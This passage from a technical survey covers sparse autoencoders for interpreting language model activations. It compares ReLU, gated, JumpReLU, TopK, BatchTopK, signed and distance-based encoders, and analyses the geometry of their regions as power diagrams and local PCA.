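Individual neurons are still polysemantic. In the layer of 10,000, each neuron takes input from about 50 of the thousand features and turns on for any of 1,225 pairs. Its bit is therefore weak evidence about any particular pair, and detecting that pair requires looking at the 25 or so neurons that its two features share. Adler and colleagues likewise describe features as codes over sets of neurons, and they consider this compatible with describing features as directions.

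Although the features determine the code, different sets of features can produce the same code. In the basis-aligned construction, no neuron turns on when only one feature is present, so all thousand single-feature inputs have the same code. Training also doesn't always produce the codes that a layer could implement. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that one trained network of 50 neurons did assign each feature a short binary code, but the toy model in *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* learned to use every neuron for every pair. Even random weights make all the ANDs readable in a wide enough layer.

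The most important assumption is that features are either true or false. If they have strengths instead, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is on for strengths of 0.6 and 0.6 but off for 0.4 and 0.4, and a single feature with strength 1.5 turns it on alone. Adler and colleagues found that their trained networks use a soft version of the gate, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b), with b adjusted to the input values. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* acknowledges that most computations in real networks may be continuous, and one of its readers guessed that they are. If so, the code would still be a function of the feature values, but a list of the features present would no longer be enough to predict it.

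## The case that the two are complementary: separating a feature's presence from its strength

If features have strengths, a description of an activation vector must give both the set of features that are present and the strength of each. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction already has this form:

x̂ = b + s₁m₁d₁ + s₂m₂d₂ + …

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and 0 if it is not, mᵢ is the latent's magnitude, dᵢ is its direction in the dictionary, and b is a constant. The zeros and ones form a binary code called the support. On the complementary view, the code determines which directions are used and the magnitudes determine how much each contributes, so a complete description needs both the code and the directions.

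This code belongs to the autoencoder and is not the activation pattern of the network's own neurons.

A standard ReLU encoder computes one number for each latent and uses it to estimate both presence and magnitude. It treats the latent as present if that number is positive. In 2024, researchers showed that using one number for both distorts the estimates, and proposed several encoders that estimate them separately.

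### Shrinkage

The distortion comes from the L1 penalty. Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent whose direction has length 1, and the activation vector lies along that direction at a distance x from the origin. If the latent outputs z, the training loss is

(x − z)² + λz.

Its slope with respect to z is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x is less than λ/2, this value is negative, so the best allowed output is zero. The best output is therefore ReLU(x − λ/2).

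With λ = 1, an input of 0.4 gives 0, an input of 1 gives 0.5 and an input of 10 gives 9.5. The penalty removes weak activations, as intended, but it also subtracts λ/2 from every activation that remains, an effect called shrinkage. Robert Tibshirani described this property of L1 penalties in 1996, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* measures shrinkage by finding the factor by which an autoencoder's reconstructions should be scaled to best match the original activations. In layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a language model from Google, the reconstructions of a ReLU autoencoder with about 28 active latents needed to be 14% longer for the best match. With a stronger penalty and about 10 active latents, they needed to be 29% longer.

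### Two jobs for one threshold

Multiplying the outputs by a constant does not undo a subtraction. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1, so that it computes ReLU(z − 1) from its reading z. One can try to repair the output with a gain of 2, or let the function jump at the threshold:

| Reading | ReLU(z − 1) | 2·ReLU(z − 1) | Jump at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

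A ReLU's threshold decides whether a latent is active and is also the point from which the ReLU measures magnitude. With a threshold of 1, readings of 2 and 3 become 1 and 2. Doubling the output corrects the first reading but turns 3 into 4. Adding 1 to the output corrects both, but the latent then outputs 1 when its feature is absent. Of these options, only a JumpReLU preserves both readings and outputs 0 when the feature is absent, because it outputs the full reading above the threshold and 0 below it.

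Setting the threshold to zero would avoid the subtraction, but interference would then often turn the latent on by mistake. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gives a toy example in which the reading has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A threshold of zero turns the latent on for half the inputs without the feature. A threshold of 1 reduces this to 16% and misses only 2% of the inputs with the feature, but a ReLU with this threshold reduces the typical magnitude from 2 to 1.

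The example assumes that the feature is present half the time. If it were present on 1% of inputs, which is more realistic for a sparse feature, only about 6% of the latent's activations would be correct at a threshold of 1. A latent for a rare feature therefore needs readings that stand out further from the interference and a threshold well above it, so the ReLU subtracts more. The paper presents the toy example as an untested aid to intuition, but the example fits the common observation that a latent's strong activations match its label much better than its weak ones do.

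### Gated autoencoders

A gated autoencoder makes the two decisions with separate parameters. For each latent it computes

gate reading: g = w_gate·(x − b_dec) + b_gate

magnitude: m = ReLU(w_mag·(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

and outputs m if g is positive and zero otherwise. The vector b_dec is the decoder's constant. To avoid doubling the size of the encoder, the two weight vectors share a direction, with w_mag = eʳ·w_gate for a learned number r. The gate and the magnitude then differ only in their scale and bias, and each latent needs just two more parameters than in a ReLU autoencoder.

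Training the gate is harder than running it. Its output is either 0 or 1, so a small change in its weights usually changes nothing, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. The training loss therefore uses the gate reading itself:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(g₁) + ReLU(g₂) + …) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖².

The first term trains the magnitudes and the dictionary. The second is an L1 penalty on the gate readings only. The third is an auxiliary loss, in which x̂_gate is the decoder's reconstruction from the positive gate readings instead of the latents' outputs. Without this loss, the gates could minimize their penalty by staying off. The penalty still shrinks the gate readings, but only their signs affect the output. The auxiliary loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken readings cannot distort the dictionary. The results got worse when the researchers unfroze it.

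With shared directions, a gated encoder is a single linear layer followed by a function with a jump:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

To see this, multiply the condition g > 0 by eʳ and rearrange. It becomes

w_mag·(x − b_dec) + b_mag > b_mag − eʳ·b_gate.

The left side is the magnitude reading before its ReLU, and the right side is the constant threshold θ. With r = 0, b_mag = 0 and b_gate = −1, the threshold is 1, and readings of 2 and 3 pass through unchanged.

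*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* compares gated and ReLU autoencoders on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Gated autoencoders take up to 50% more computation to train, so the ReLU autoencoders had 50% more latents. The measure of quality was loss recovered, which is 100% if the language model predicts text equally well with the reconstructions in place of its activations, and 0% if it does no better than with a vector of zeros. In layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a ReLU autoencoder recovered 97% with 28 active latents, and a gated one did the same with 12. The gated autoencoder's reconstructions also had almost exactly the right length. Across many layers, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered.

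Only a small part of this gain came from correcting the magnitudes. The researchers froze the directions of a trained ReLU autoencoder and trained a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap, so they concluded that gated training helps mainly by finding better directions. Another test suggests that pressure for sparsity can harm the directions. The researchers discarded the encoders and used an iterative search to choose latents from each dictionary. When the search could use only 10 latents, dictionaries trained with about 100 active latents did better than those trained with about 10. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage overall.

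Gated latents were not clearly easier to interpret. They scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, across 342 blind ratings on a scale from 0 ("no") to 2 ("yes"). The ratings came from twelve rater slots, five for Pythia and seven for Gemma.

### Learning the threshold directly

The gated design still uses an L1 penalty as a substitute for counting active latents. If the penalty is instead a fixed λ for each active latent (an L0 penalty), the loss in the one-latent problem is x² when the latent is off and λ when it reproduces x exactly. The best choice is to output x in full if x² is greater than λ and zero otherwise, which is a JumpReLU with a threshold of √λ. *AbsTopK* (2025) proves a general version of this correspondence, in which the L1 penalty gives a ReLU and the L0 penalty gives a JumpReLU.

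Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained autoencoders this way, with a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent and the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents).

For a single input, this loss stays constant as a threshold moves, then jumps when the threshold passes the latent's reading. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, because raising the threshold slightly turns the latent off for only a few of them. The slope of that average depends on how many readings lie near the threshold and how much the latent helps to reconstruct those borderline inputs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope with a straight-through estimator, which gives the jump an artificial slope within a narrow window around the threshold. Only inputs with readings inside the window move the threshold. The threshold settles where turning the latent on for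 a borderline input reduces the squared error by λ on average.

The penalty affects only the thresholds. All other parameters learn only from the reconstruction error, so nothing pushes the magnitudes down. A variant of the loss replaces the penalty with a target for the average number of active latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses targets of 80 and 160.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents and eight billion tokens of training data, at three layers and three sites within each. With the same number of active latents, JumpReLU autoencoders disturbed the model's predictions less than gated ones did, and about as little as TopK autoencoders or slightly less. Five people rated 405 latents and found those from the three designs similarly interpretable. In an automated test, a language model wrote a description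 of each latent and then predicted its activations from the description. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher than gated ones, but scores differed much more between latents of the same design, and even an untrained autoencoder scored clearly above zero.

JumpReLU autoencoders had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. An L1 penalty discourages a latent from being strongly active all the time, but the L0 penalty for an active latent is the same however strong its activation is.

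### Presence by rank

TopK encoders compute a reading for every latent, keep the k largest and set the rest to zero. They have no sparsity penalty, so training minimizes only the reconstruction error. Makhzani and Frey proposed the idea in 2013, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models.

Whether a latent is present now depends on the other latents' readings. With k = 2, the third latent is off when the readings are (3, 2, 1.9) but on when they are (3, 0.5, 1.9), although its own reading is the same. The magnitude of an active latent is still its reading, with nothing subtracted.

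Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing the set of latents that a trained encoder activated, then adjusting only their magnitudes to reconstruct the activations as well as possible. The magnitudes rose on average in ReLU autoencoders, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down, but showed no such bias in TopK autoencoders. The adjustment improved both designs but closed only part of the gap between them. Similarly, correcting the magnitudes explained only a small part of the improvement from gated autoencoders. Choosing better latents and learning better directions seem to matter more than estimating the chosen latents' magnitudes accurately.

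On GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity and about as well as the gated design, and it changed the model's predictions less than either. Gao and colleagues also described latents by short text patterns that activate them. The patterns for TopK latents caught more than 1.5 times as many activations as those for ReLU latents, with at least 0.9 times the precision. One likely reason is that TopK removes weak activations, which are often spurious.

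Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Yet the autoencoder's loss recovered was 98.2%. This metric uses replacing activations with zeros as its baseline, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 97% in the gated experiments is therefore less impressive than it looks.

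A fixed k forces every input to have the same number of active latents, which Gao and colleagues considered a likely weakness. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the n·k largest readings across a batch of n inputs. For example, take k = 2 and a batch of two inputs with readings (3, 2, 1.9) and (3, 0.5, 0.4). The four largest readings are 3, 3, 2 and 1.9, so the first input gets three active latents and the second gets one. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference using Lagrange multipliers, which act as a penalty on each additional active latent. TopK sets a separate penalty for every input, while BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch.

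A latent's state should not depend on which other inputs are in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore take the smallest activation kept in each batch, average it over many batches, and use the result as a fixed threshold. The encoder then becomes a JumpReLU with the same threshold for all latents. Between one and more than 80 latents were active per input. The marker at the start of each text carries little information and activated very few.

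BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also did better than JumpReLU in GPT-2 small, but the results in Gemma were mixed. There, BatchTopK's reconstructions were closer to the original activations at every sparsity level, but they disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU's only when about 16 latents were active.

### Later comparisons

Each of these 2024 papers found that its own design matched or outperformed its rivals on most measures. The papers are hard to compare because they differ in the number of latents, the measure of quality and the treatment of dead latents, which are latents that have stopped activating. Shi and colleagues point this out for gated and TopK autoencoders.

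In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs under the same conditions. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders, and ReLU came last. With 100 to 500 active latents, the designs with a gate, jump or ranking performed nearly equally, and ReLU was still behind. Separating presence from magnitude therefore clearly helps, but how they are separated matters mainly when few latents are active.

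More recent measurements are consistent with this. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) replaces the fixed activation function with a learned one. In one comparison, reconstructions from a ReLU autoencoder with 44 active latents raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.73. The increase was 0.42 for a learned function that started as a ReLU, with 45 active latents, and 0.34 for TopK, with 40.

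Better reconstruction did not reliably make latents more useful. Karvonen and colleagues also measured how well single latents match known concepts and whether changing one concept leaves others alone. The Matryoshka autoencoder did best on five of their eight measures, although it was only average at reconstruction. It selects latents exactly as BatchTopK does, but the first part of its dictionary must also be able to reconstruct the activations without the rest. Its advantage therefore comes from how it learns directions, not from how it decides which latents are present. Wide ReLU autoencoders with more than 200 active latents were the worst at reconstruction but the best at classifying texts with a single latent.

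### Latents with a sign

All the encoders so far produce only positive magnitudes. A property with two opposite sides, such as pressure that is too high or too low, then needs two latents with opposite directions. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the gate three states instead of two. Each latent takes the dot product t of its dictionary direction with the centered activations and computes a gate reading π = αt + β. Its output is

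ReLU(g⁺t + c) if π > δ⁺,

−ReLU(−g⁻t + c) if π < −δ⁻,

and 0 otherwise. The thresholds δ⁺ and δ⁻ set the limits of presence on each side, while the gains g⁺ and g⁻ and the constant c set the magnitudes. With thresholds and gains of 1 and no constants, readings of 3, 0.5 and −2 give 3, 0 and −2. As in the original gated design, nothing subtracts the threshold from the magnitude.

If a fraction p of all features formed exact opposite pairs, this encoder would need only 1 − p/2 times as many latents. Each latent has three extra parameters, so in a layer with 2,048 dimensions the design saves parameters once p exceeds about 0.3%. Nobody knows the value of p, but Wieciech and colleagues found that between 4% and 77% of the trained latents were active often enough on both sides to measure each side separately.

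The comparison between signed and gated autoencoders covered three sites in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 64 active latents, a signed autoencoder with 16,384 latents explained nearly the same share of the variance as a gated one with 32,768, ranging from 0.8 percentage points less to 2.2 points more. The signed autoencoder's share of dead latents was also 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

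Part of this advantage comes from comparing a small dictionary with a large one that had many dead latents. Against a gated autoencoder of equal size, the signed version explained 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more of the variance in the outputs of the models' feedforward layers, but it was equal or slightly worse at the other four sites. During training, 98% of latents died without the auxiliary loss. With 32,768 latents, some runs on SmolLM3-3B collapsed to reconstructions much worse than a constant guess. Small initial thresholds and resets for dead latents prevented this collapse.

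The two sides of a signed latent seldom have opposite meanings. In a blind review, judges could rarely name an opposition between them, or between gated latents with nearly opposite directions. Yet changing a signed latent's value moved the model's behavior in both directions, while pairs of opposite gated latents did not work this way. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that the sign mainly makes better use of the dictionary's capacity. The gate's third state distinguishes two uses of a direction, but it does not show that the network represents a property together with its opposite.

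### One direction for presence and strength

These encoders only partly separate presence from magnitude. The usual gated design, JumpReLU and TopK all compute both from the same dot product. In a JumpReLU encoder, the pre-activation and the threshold together determine whether the latent is present, so the presence bit adds no further information about the input. The encoder has separate parameters for presence and magnitude, but it doesn't use any other part of the activations to determine presence.

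Some properties seem to need separate evidence that they are present. A sentence that mentions a temperature of zero degrees and one that mentions no temperature could both have a value of zero along a temperature direction. To distinguish them, an encoder would have to detect the mention along one direction and measure the temperature along another.

A gated autoencoder can use one direction to detect a feature and another to measure its strength if its gate and magnitude have independent weights. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tests this on the neurons of a one-layer language model. Independent weights gave slightly worse results than shared directions, which is some evidence that one direction is enough for most latents. But the model was very small, and the test measured only sparsity and loss recovered, so a few latents that needed two directions could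 have gone unnoticed.

Nor does the success of these encoders show that language models themselves separate presence from strength. Shrinkage is a consequence of the L1 penalty and would occur with any data. Bricken and colleagues' worry that an encoder might find features the network cannot use applies to jumps too, since networks contain no such discontinuities, though the gated paper reports no sign of this. A network can also come close to a jump with two ReLU neurons:

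10·ReLU(z − 0.9) − 9·ReLU(z − 1).

The output is 0 up to z = 0.9, rises steeply to 1 at z = 1, and equals z from there on. A network could separate presence from strength in this way, but the autoencoder experiments do not test whether any network does.

### Where a threshold falls

A sparse autoencoder's active latents are useful as a list of features only if each latent switches on where its concept begins. Training does not directly reward this. With an L0 penalty of weight λ, a single latent's threshold is √λ. A feature with a strength of 1.5 is therefore present according to an autoencoder trained with λ = 1, where the threshold is 1, and absent according to one trained with λ = 4, where the threshold is 2, even though the language model and the text are the same. A TopK encoder must drop a feature when an input has k + 1 of them, and it may add false ones when an input has fewer than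 k.

The number of active latents (L0) also affects the directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained with the wrong L0 learn incorrect features. It focuses on BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, which it describes as the state of the art. Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model in advance. Good performance does not confirm that the chosen L0 is right, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that it does not guarantee reproducible latents.

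A small sparsity penalty would not solve the problem, because the set of active latents that gives the best reconstruction can differ from the set of concepts that apply. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for mammals and another for pigs. A text about pigs should activate both, but the autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent off. The mammal latent then means "mammals except pigs", an effect called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a latent for words that start with S might respond to 95% of such words and miss the rest for no apparent reason. Shi and colleagues report that a Matryoshka autoencoder reduced the score on one measure of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explaining two percentage points less of the variance. It did this by requiring the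 general latents to reconstruct the input without the more specific ones, and it kept the same rule for deciding whether a feature is present.

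## Sparse autoencoder encoders cut space into regions too

A sparse autoencoder describes activations by directions, but it is also a small neural network with a nonlinear layer, so it has regions too. These regions divide the space of activation vectors that the autoencoder reconstructs, and they need not coincide with the activation regions of the network under study.

### One affine map for each support

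ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders behave alike once the support is known. As Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, point out, each of them passes on the readings of the latents in the support S and sets the rest to zero. If P_S is the matrix that does this, then for every input with the support S the reconstruction is

x̂ = W_dec P_S (W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec.

Everything on the right except x is constant, so the map is affine. Its linear part is the sum of dᵢwᵢᵀ over the latents in S, where wᵢ is a latent's read-off vector and dᵢ is its dictionary direction. The linear part of a network's own ReLU layer has the same form, but the autoencoder's maps have low rank. The rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the output can move, is at most the number of latents in S. Activation vectors in the language model Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 coordinates, but an autoencoder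 with 40 active latents maps each region onto a flat surface with at most 40 dimensions.

The set of inputs with a given support is convex for all three encoders, because a list of linear inequalities defines it. The boundaries are in different places, and the reconstruction behaves differently there:

| Encoder | Boundary | Jump in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0 | none |
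| JumpReLU | wᵢ·x + bᵢ = θᵢ | θᵢdᵢ |
| TopK | a tie between the readings ranked K and K + 1 | t(dᵢ − dⱼ), if both readings equal t |

A ReLU latent's output falls to zero as the input approaches the latent's hyperplane, so the reconstruction is continuous. With TopK, one latent replaces another where their pre-activations are equal, so no latent has its own hyperplane. The reconstruction changes little at the switch if the two latents have similar decoder directions.

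Some language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, which divide their input space into the same kind of cells as a TopK encoder. In each of these layers, a router computes an affine score for each of several subnetworks, called experts, and runs only the k experts with the highest scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen et al., 2026) proves that an input moved by random noise almost surely leaves its cell at a tie between exactly two experts. It also proves that, within a ball around the origin, ties among three or more experts account for a vanishing share of the space near the boundaries as the ball grows. When a small change in the activations changes which latents are active in a TopK encoder, it therefore typically swaps one latent for another.

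### TopK cells form a power diagram

A Voronoi diagram assigns every point to the nearest of several centroids. A power diagram also gives each centroid μᵢ a weight αᵢ, and assigns each point x to the centroid with the smallest power distance, |x − μᵢ|² − αᵢ. A larger weight enlarges a centroid's cell, but the boundaries stay flat. In a K-th order power diagram, each cell contains the points that have the same K closest centroids by power distance.

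Budd and colleagues prove that the cells of a TopK encoder form a K-th order power diagram with centroids wᵢ and weights 2bᵢ + |wᵢ|². To see why, expand the square:

|x − wᵢ|² − (2bᵢ + |wᵢ|²) = |x|² − 2(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Because |x|² is the same for every latent, ranking the latents from largest to smallest reading gives the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest power distance.

Suppose three latents in the plane, with K = 1, have read-off vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1) and biases 0, 0 and 2. Their weights are then 4, 4 and 6.

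| Input | Readings | Power distances | Active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4, 2, −1 | −3, 1, 7 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 2, 1 | 1, −3, −1 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1, 0, 1.5 | −1.75, 0.25, −2.75 | 3 |

The point (0.5, 0) is closest to the first centroid by ordinary distance, but it falls in the third cell because the third centroid has a larger weight. The three cells meet at (0.5, 0.5), where every reading is 1. If the third bias were zero, they would meet at the origin, and only the direction of an input would determine which latent is active. If the read-off vectors also had equal lengths, the weights would be equal and the cells would form a Voronoi diagram.

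With K = 2, the encoder drops only the latent with the lowest reading. Each of the three possible supports still has a convex cell, but the set of inputs that activate latent 1 now combines two cells and is no longer convex. Latent 1 is on at (0.2, 3) and at (0.2, −1). Halfway between them, at (0.2, 1), the readings are 0.4, 2 and 0.8, so latent 1 has the lowest reading and is off, although its reading is 0.4 at all three points. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, call this effect rank interference. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent, by contrast, is active on a half-space, whatever the other latents' readings are.

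Every K-th order power diagram is also an ordinary power diagram, in which the centroid for a support is the mean of its latents' read-off vectors. In the example, the support {1, 2} has the centroid (1, 1). Not every ordinary power diagram is a K-th order one, because a TopK encoder cannot place its cells independently of one another. Budd and colleagues illustrate this with a mistaken example, claiming that the six corners of a regular hexagon cannot be the pairwise means of four vectors. The vectors (0, 0), (−2, 0), (1, √3) and (1, −√3) have these corners as their pairwise means, and the proof considers only one way of matching pairs to corners. Some power diagrams with six cells are still out of reach for four latents, since six centroids in the plane and their weights take 18 numbers, while four latents have only 12.

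*The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) showed that power diagrams also describe ordinary network layers with piecewise affine and convex nonlinearities, which include ReLU. In a ReLU layer, the units that are on form the set with the largest possible sum of readings, because adding a unit with a negative reading, or leaving out one with a positive reading, lowers the sum. Each possible set acts like a single unit whose read-off vector and bias are the sums over its members, so the expansion above turns the comparison of these sums into a comparison of power distances. The same argument covers the encoder of a ReLU autoencoder. There, the two descriptions that the polytope lens contrasts share one geometry, because the latents' read-off vectors generate the cells.

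### A shared dictionary or local coordinates

K-means clustering divides data into cells around k centroids, chosen to minimize the squared distances from points to their centroids. Budd and colleagues treat k-means as a very simple autoencoder. Its code has a single 1, which identifies the point's cell, and its decoder replaces the point with the cell's centroid. A sparse autoencoder, unlike k-means, can have several latents active at once, so it can have far more regions than latents. Its output can also vary within a region.

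An autoencoder that could use any affine map of limited rank in each region would do better still. Budd and colleagues prove that its best reconstruction in a region with mean x̄ is

x̂ = x̄ + (ξ₁·(x − x̄))ξ₁ + (ξ₂·(x − x̄))ξ₂ + …,

where ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1 along which the region's data vary most. Finding such directions is called principal component analysis (PCA), and here each region gets its own. If every coordinate costs a penalty of λ, it pays to keep a direction only when the variance along it exceeds λ. With λ = 1, a region with variances of 5, 2 and 0.1 keeps two directions, so the number of coordinates follows the local dimension of the data. No sparse autoencoder with the same regions and ranks can have a smaller squared error, because its own affine maps are among the candidates.

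In a small test, Budd and colleagues drew 100 points in the plane from three clusters and trained TopK autoencoders with 80 latents and a K of 1 or 3. The autoencoders had smaller errors than k-means with three centroids, but larger errors than the same three cells with one principal direction each. The theorem doesn't guarantee this order, since the autoencoders could have many more than three regions. An autoencoder with K = 3 could even reconstruct every point exactly by keeping two latents always on as coordinate axes, so the result reflects how the autoencoders trained as well as what they can represent.

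Local PCA gains accuracy by fitting separate coordinates in each region, so the first coordinate in one region is unrelated to the first coordinate in another. A sparse autoencoder uses one dictionary for all regions. If latent 1 belongs to the supports {1, 2} and {1, 3}, it adds a multiple of the same vector d₁ in both regions, and the same read-off vector w₁ determines the multiple. A latent is regional because it is active only in regions whose support includes it, and directional because its direction is the same in all of them.

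The encoder alone determines the regions, and once it is fixed, finding the best decoder is a linear least-squares problem with an exact solution. Budd and colleagues used this to train autoencoders by alternately adjusting the encoder and solving for the decoder. With ReLU latents, their method worked better than ordinary training on handwritten digits and on Gemma-2-2B, especially when data were scarce. With TopK latents on Gemma, it was unstable unless K was in the hundreds, and even then it was slightly or substantially worse than ordinary training.

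### Local coordinates in language models

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applies a method close to the free autoencoder to the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The method, a mixture of factor analyzers, fits up to 32,000 Gaussian clouds to the activations. Each cloud has a centroid and its own ten directions, and the borders between clouds are gradual. The method represents an activation vector as a cloud's centroid plus an offset within that cloud's ten-dimensional subspace.

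One cloud in Llama covers film and fiction genres. Its first direction promotes words such as "fantasy" and "realms", and its third promotes "detective" and "spy". In a cloud for the word "National", the first direction is about historic registers and the third is about commissions and committees. The meaning of a coordinate therefore depends on its cloud, as the theory predicts. Even within one cloud, rotating the set of directions gives an equally good fit, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the subspace as a whole instead of its individual axes.

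They also measured the share of each reconstruction that people could interpret, weighting every component by its length. The share was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for published sparse autoencoders. This comparison favors the mixture because it has only two components to judge per activation vector, while a sparse autoencoder has many active latents. The standards also differed, since a latent counted as interpretable if its existing description fitted the text, whereas annotators judged an offset by whether the vector's nearest neighbors in the cloud shared a concept.

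A test based on interventions is more informative. The task was to find the part of an activation vector that carries a given variable, such as a city's continent, and change only that part to change the model's answer. On Gemma, the mixture scored 86% for continents and the sparse autoencoder 72%. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, they scored 80% and 65%. When Shafran and colleagues allowed only centroids, the continent score stayed at 86%, but the multiple-choice score fell to 39%. Region membership was therefore enough for the continent, but the answer's position depended on where the vector lay within its region.

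The clouds do not match concepts one to one either. Of 670 clouds, 61% had at least one cloud on the same theme among their three nearest neighbors, and for 20%, all three neighbors shared the theme. "Emotions", for example, spans several neighboring clouds, including one for happiness and another for surprise.

### Which concepts an encoder can isolate

A latent isolates a concept only if it activates on exactly the inputs that have that concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) calls the set of inputs that activate a latent its receptive field, and argues that every encoder builds in an assumption about how concepts lie in activation space. ReLU and JumpReLU receptive fields are half-spaces, so they suit concepts that one flat boundary can separate from everything else. If a TopK encoder has no separate biases for its latents, its receptive fields are unions of wedges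 that meet at a point, so they suit concepts that differ in angle. Because K is the same for every input, TopK also suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

To test the first assumption, Hindupur and colleagues generated six round clusters of points in the plane, each representing a concept, spaced 60° apart and alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. A single line can separate an outer cluster from the other five. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster. They measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a latent's activations that occur on the concept's points) and recall (the share of the concept's points that activate the latent).

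ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. A half-plane oriented directly toward an inner cluster also contains the two neighboring outer clusters, so its recall is 1, its precision is one third, and its F1 is 0.5. Tilting the half-plane could exclude one of those neighbors and raise F1 to 0.67, so the geometry explains most of the failure but not all of it.

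TopK latents had similar, fairly low scores on both clusters, although the best latent isolated the outer cluster well. When many latents were active, TopK reconstructed the points far more accurately than the other encoders because it had learned to use two latents as perpendicular axes for the whole plane. Together, those two latents describe every point, but neither isolates a concept.

In the experiment, the ReLU latents activated for the inner cluster but also for other clusters, so a researcher would find a polysemantic latent and might blame the network for it. This failure is subtler than the one described in a plain-language summary of the work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which states that a latent will never activate for a concept outside its encoder's geometric bounds.

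The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and had about the same total variance. TopK's error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension. This is because, if one cell covers a cluster that varies equally in D dimensions, an affine map of rank K can reproduce at most K/D of the variance, so an error below 20% needs a K above 0.8D. Hindupur and colleagues tried only powers of two from 4 upward, and for each cluster the first power of two above 0.8D also exceeds D. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, which can activate more latents for some clusters than for others, stayed under 20% for nearly all clusters and settings.

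Hindupur and colleagues did not test BatchTopK. After training, it runs as a JumpReLU, so its receptive fields are half-spaces. It should therefore handle clusters of different dimensions but still do poorly on the inner clusters in the plane.

### An encoder built from distances

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, to avoid both failures. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder computes the squared distance from the input to every prototype. It multiplies these distances by −λ and applies sparsemax, which subtracts the same amount from every value and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the outputs add up to 1. With λ = 1, squared distances of 1, 1.5 and 3 give outputs of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The number of active latents can vary, and each latent responds to inputs near its prototype. The code is continuous and affine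 within each region because the |x|² terms in the squared distances cancel, as they do in a power diagram.

SpaDE's best latents scored an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents also matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower and did best at a different sparsity for each part of speech. In DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the highest scores for all ten classes of photographs and perfect scores for four, including French horns and gas pumps.

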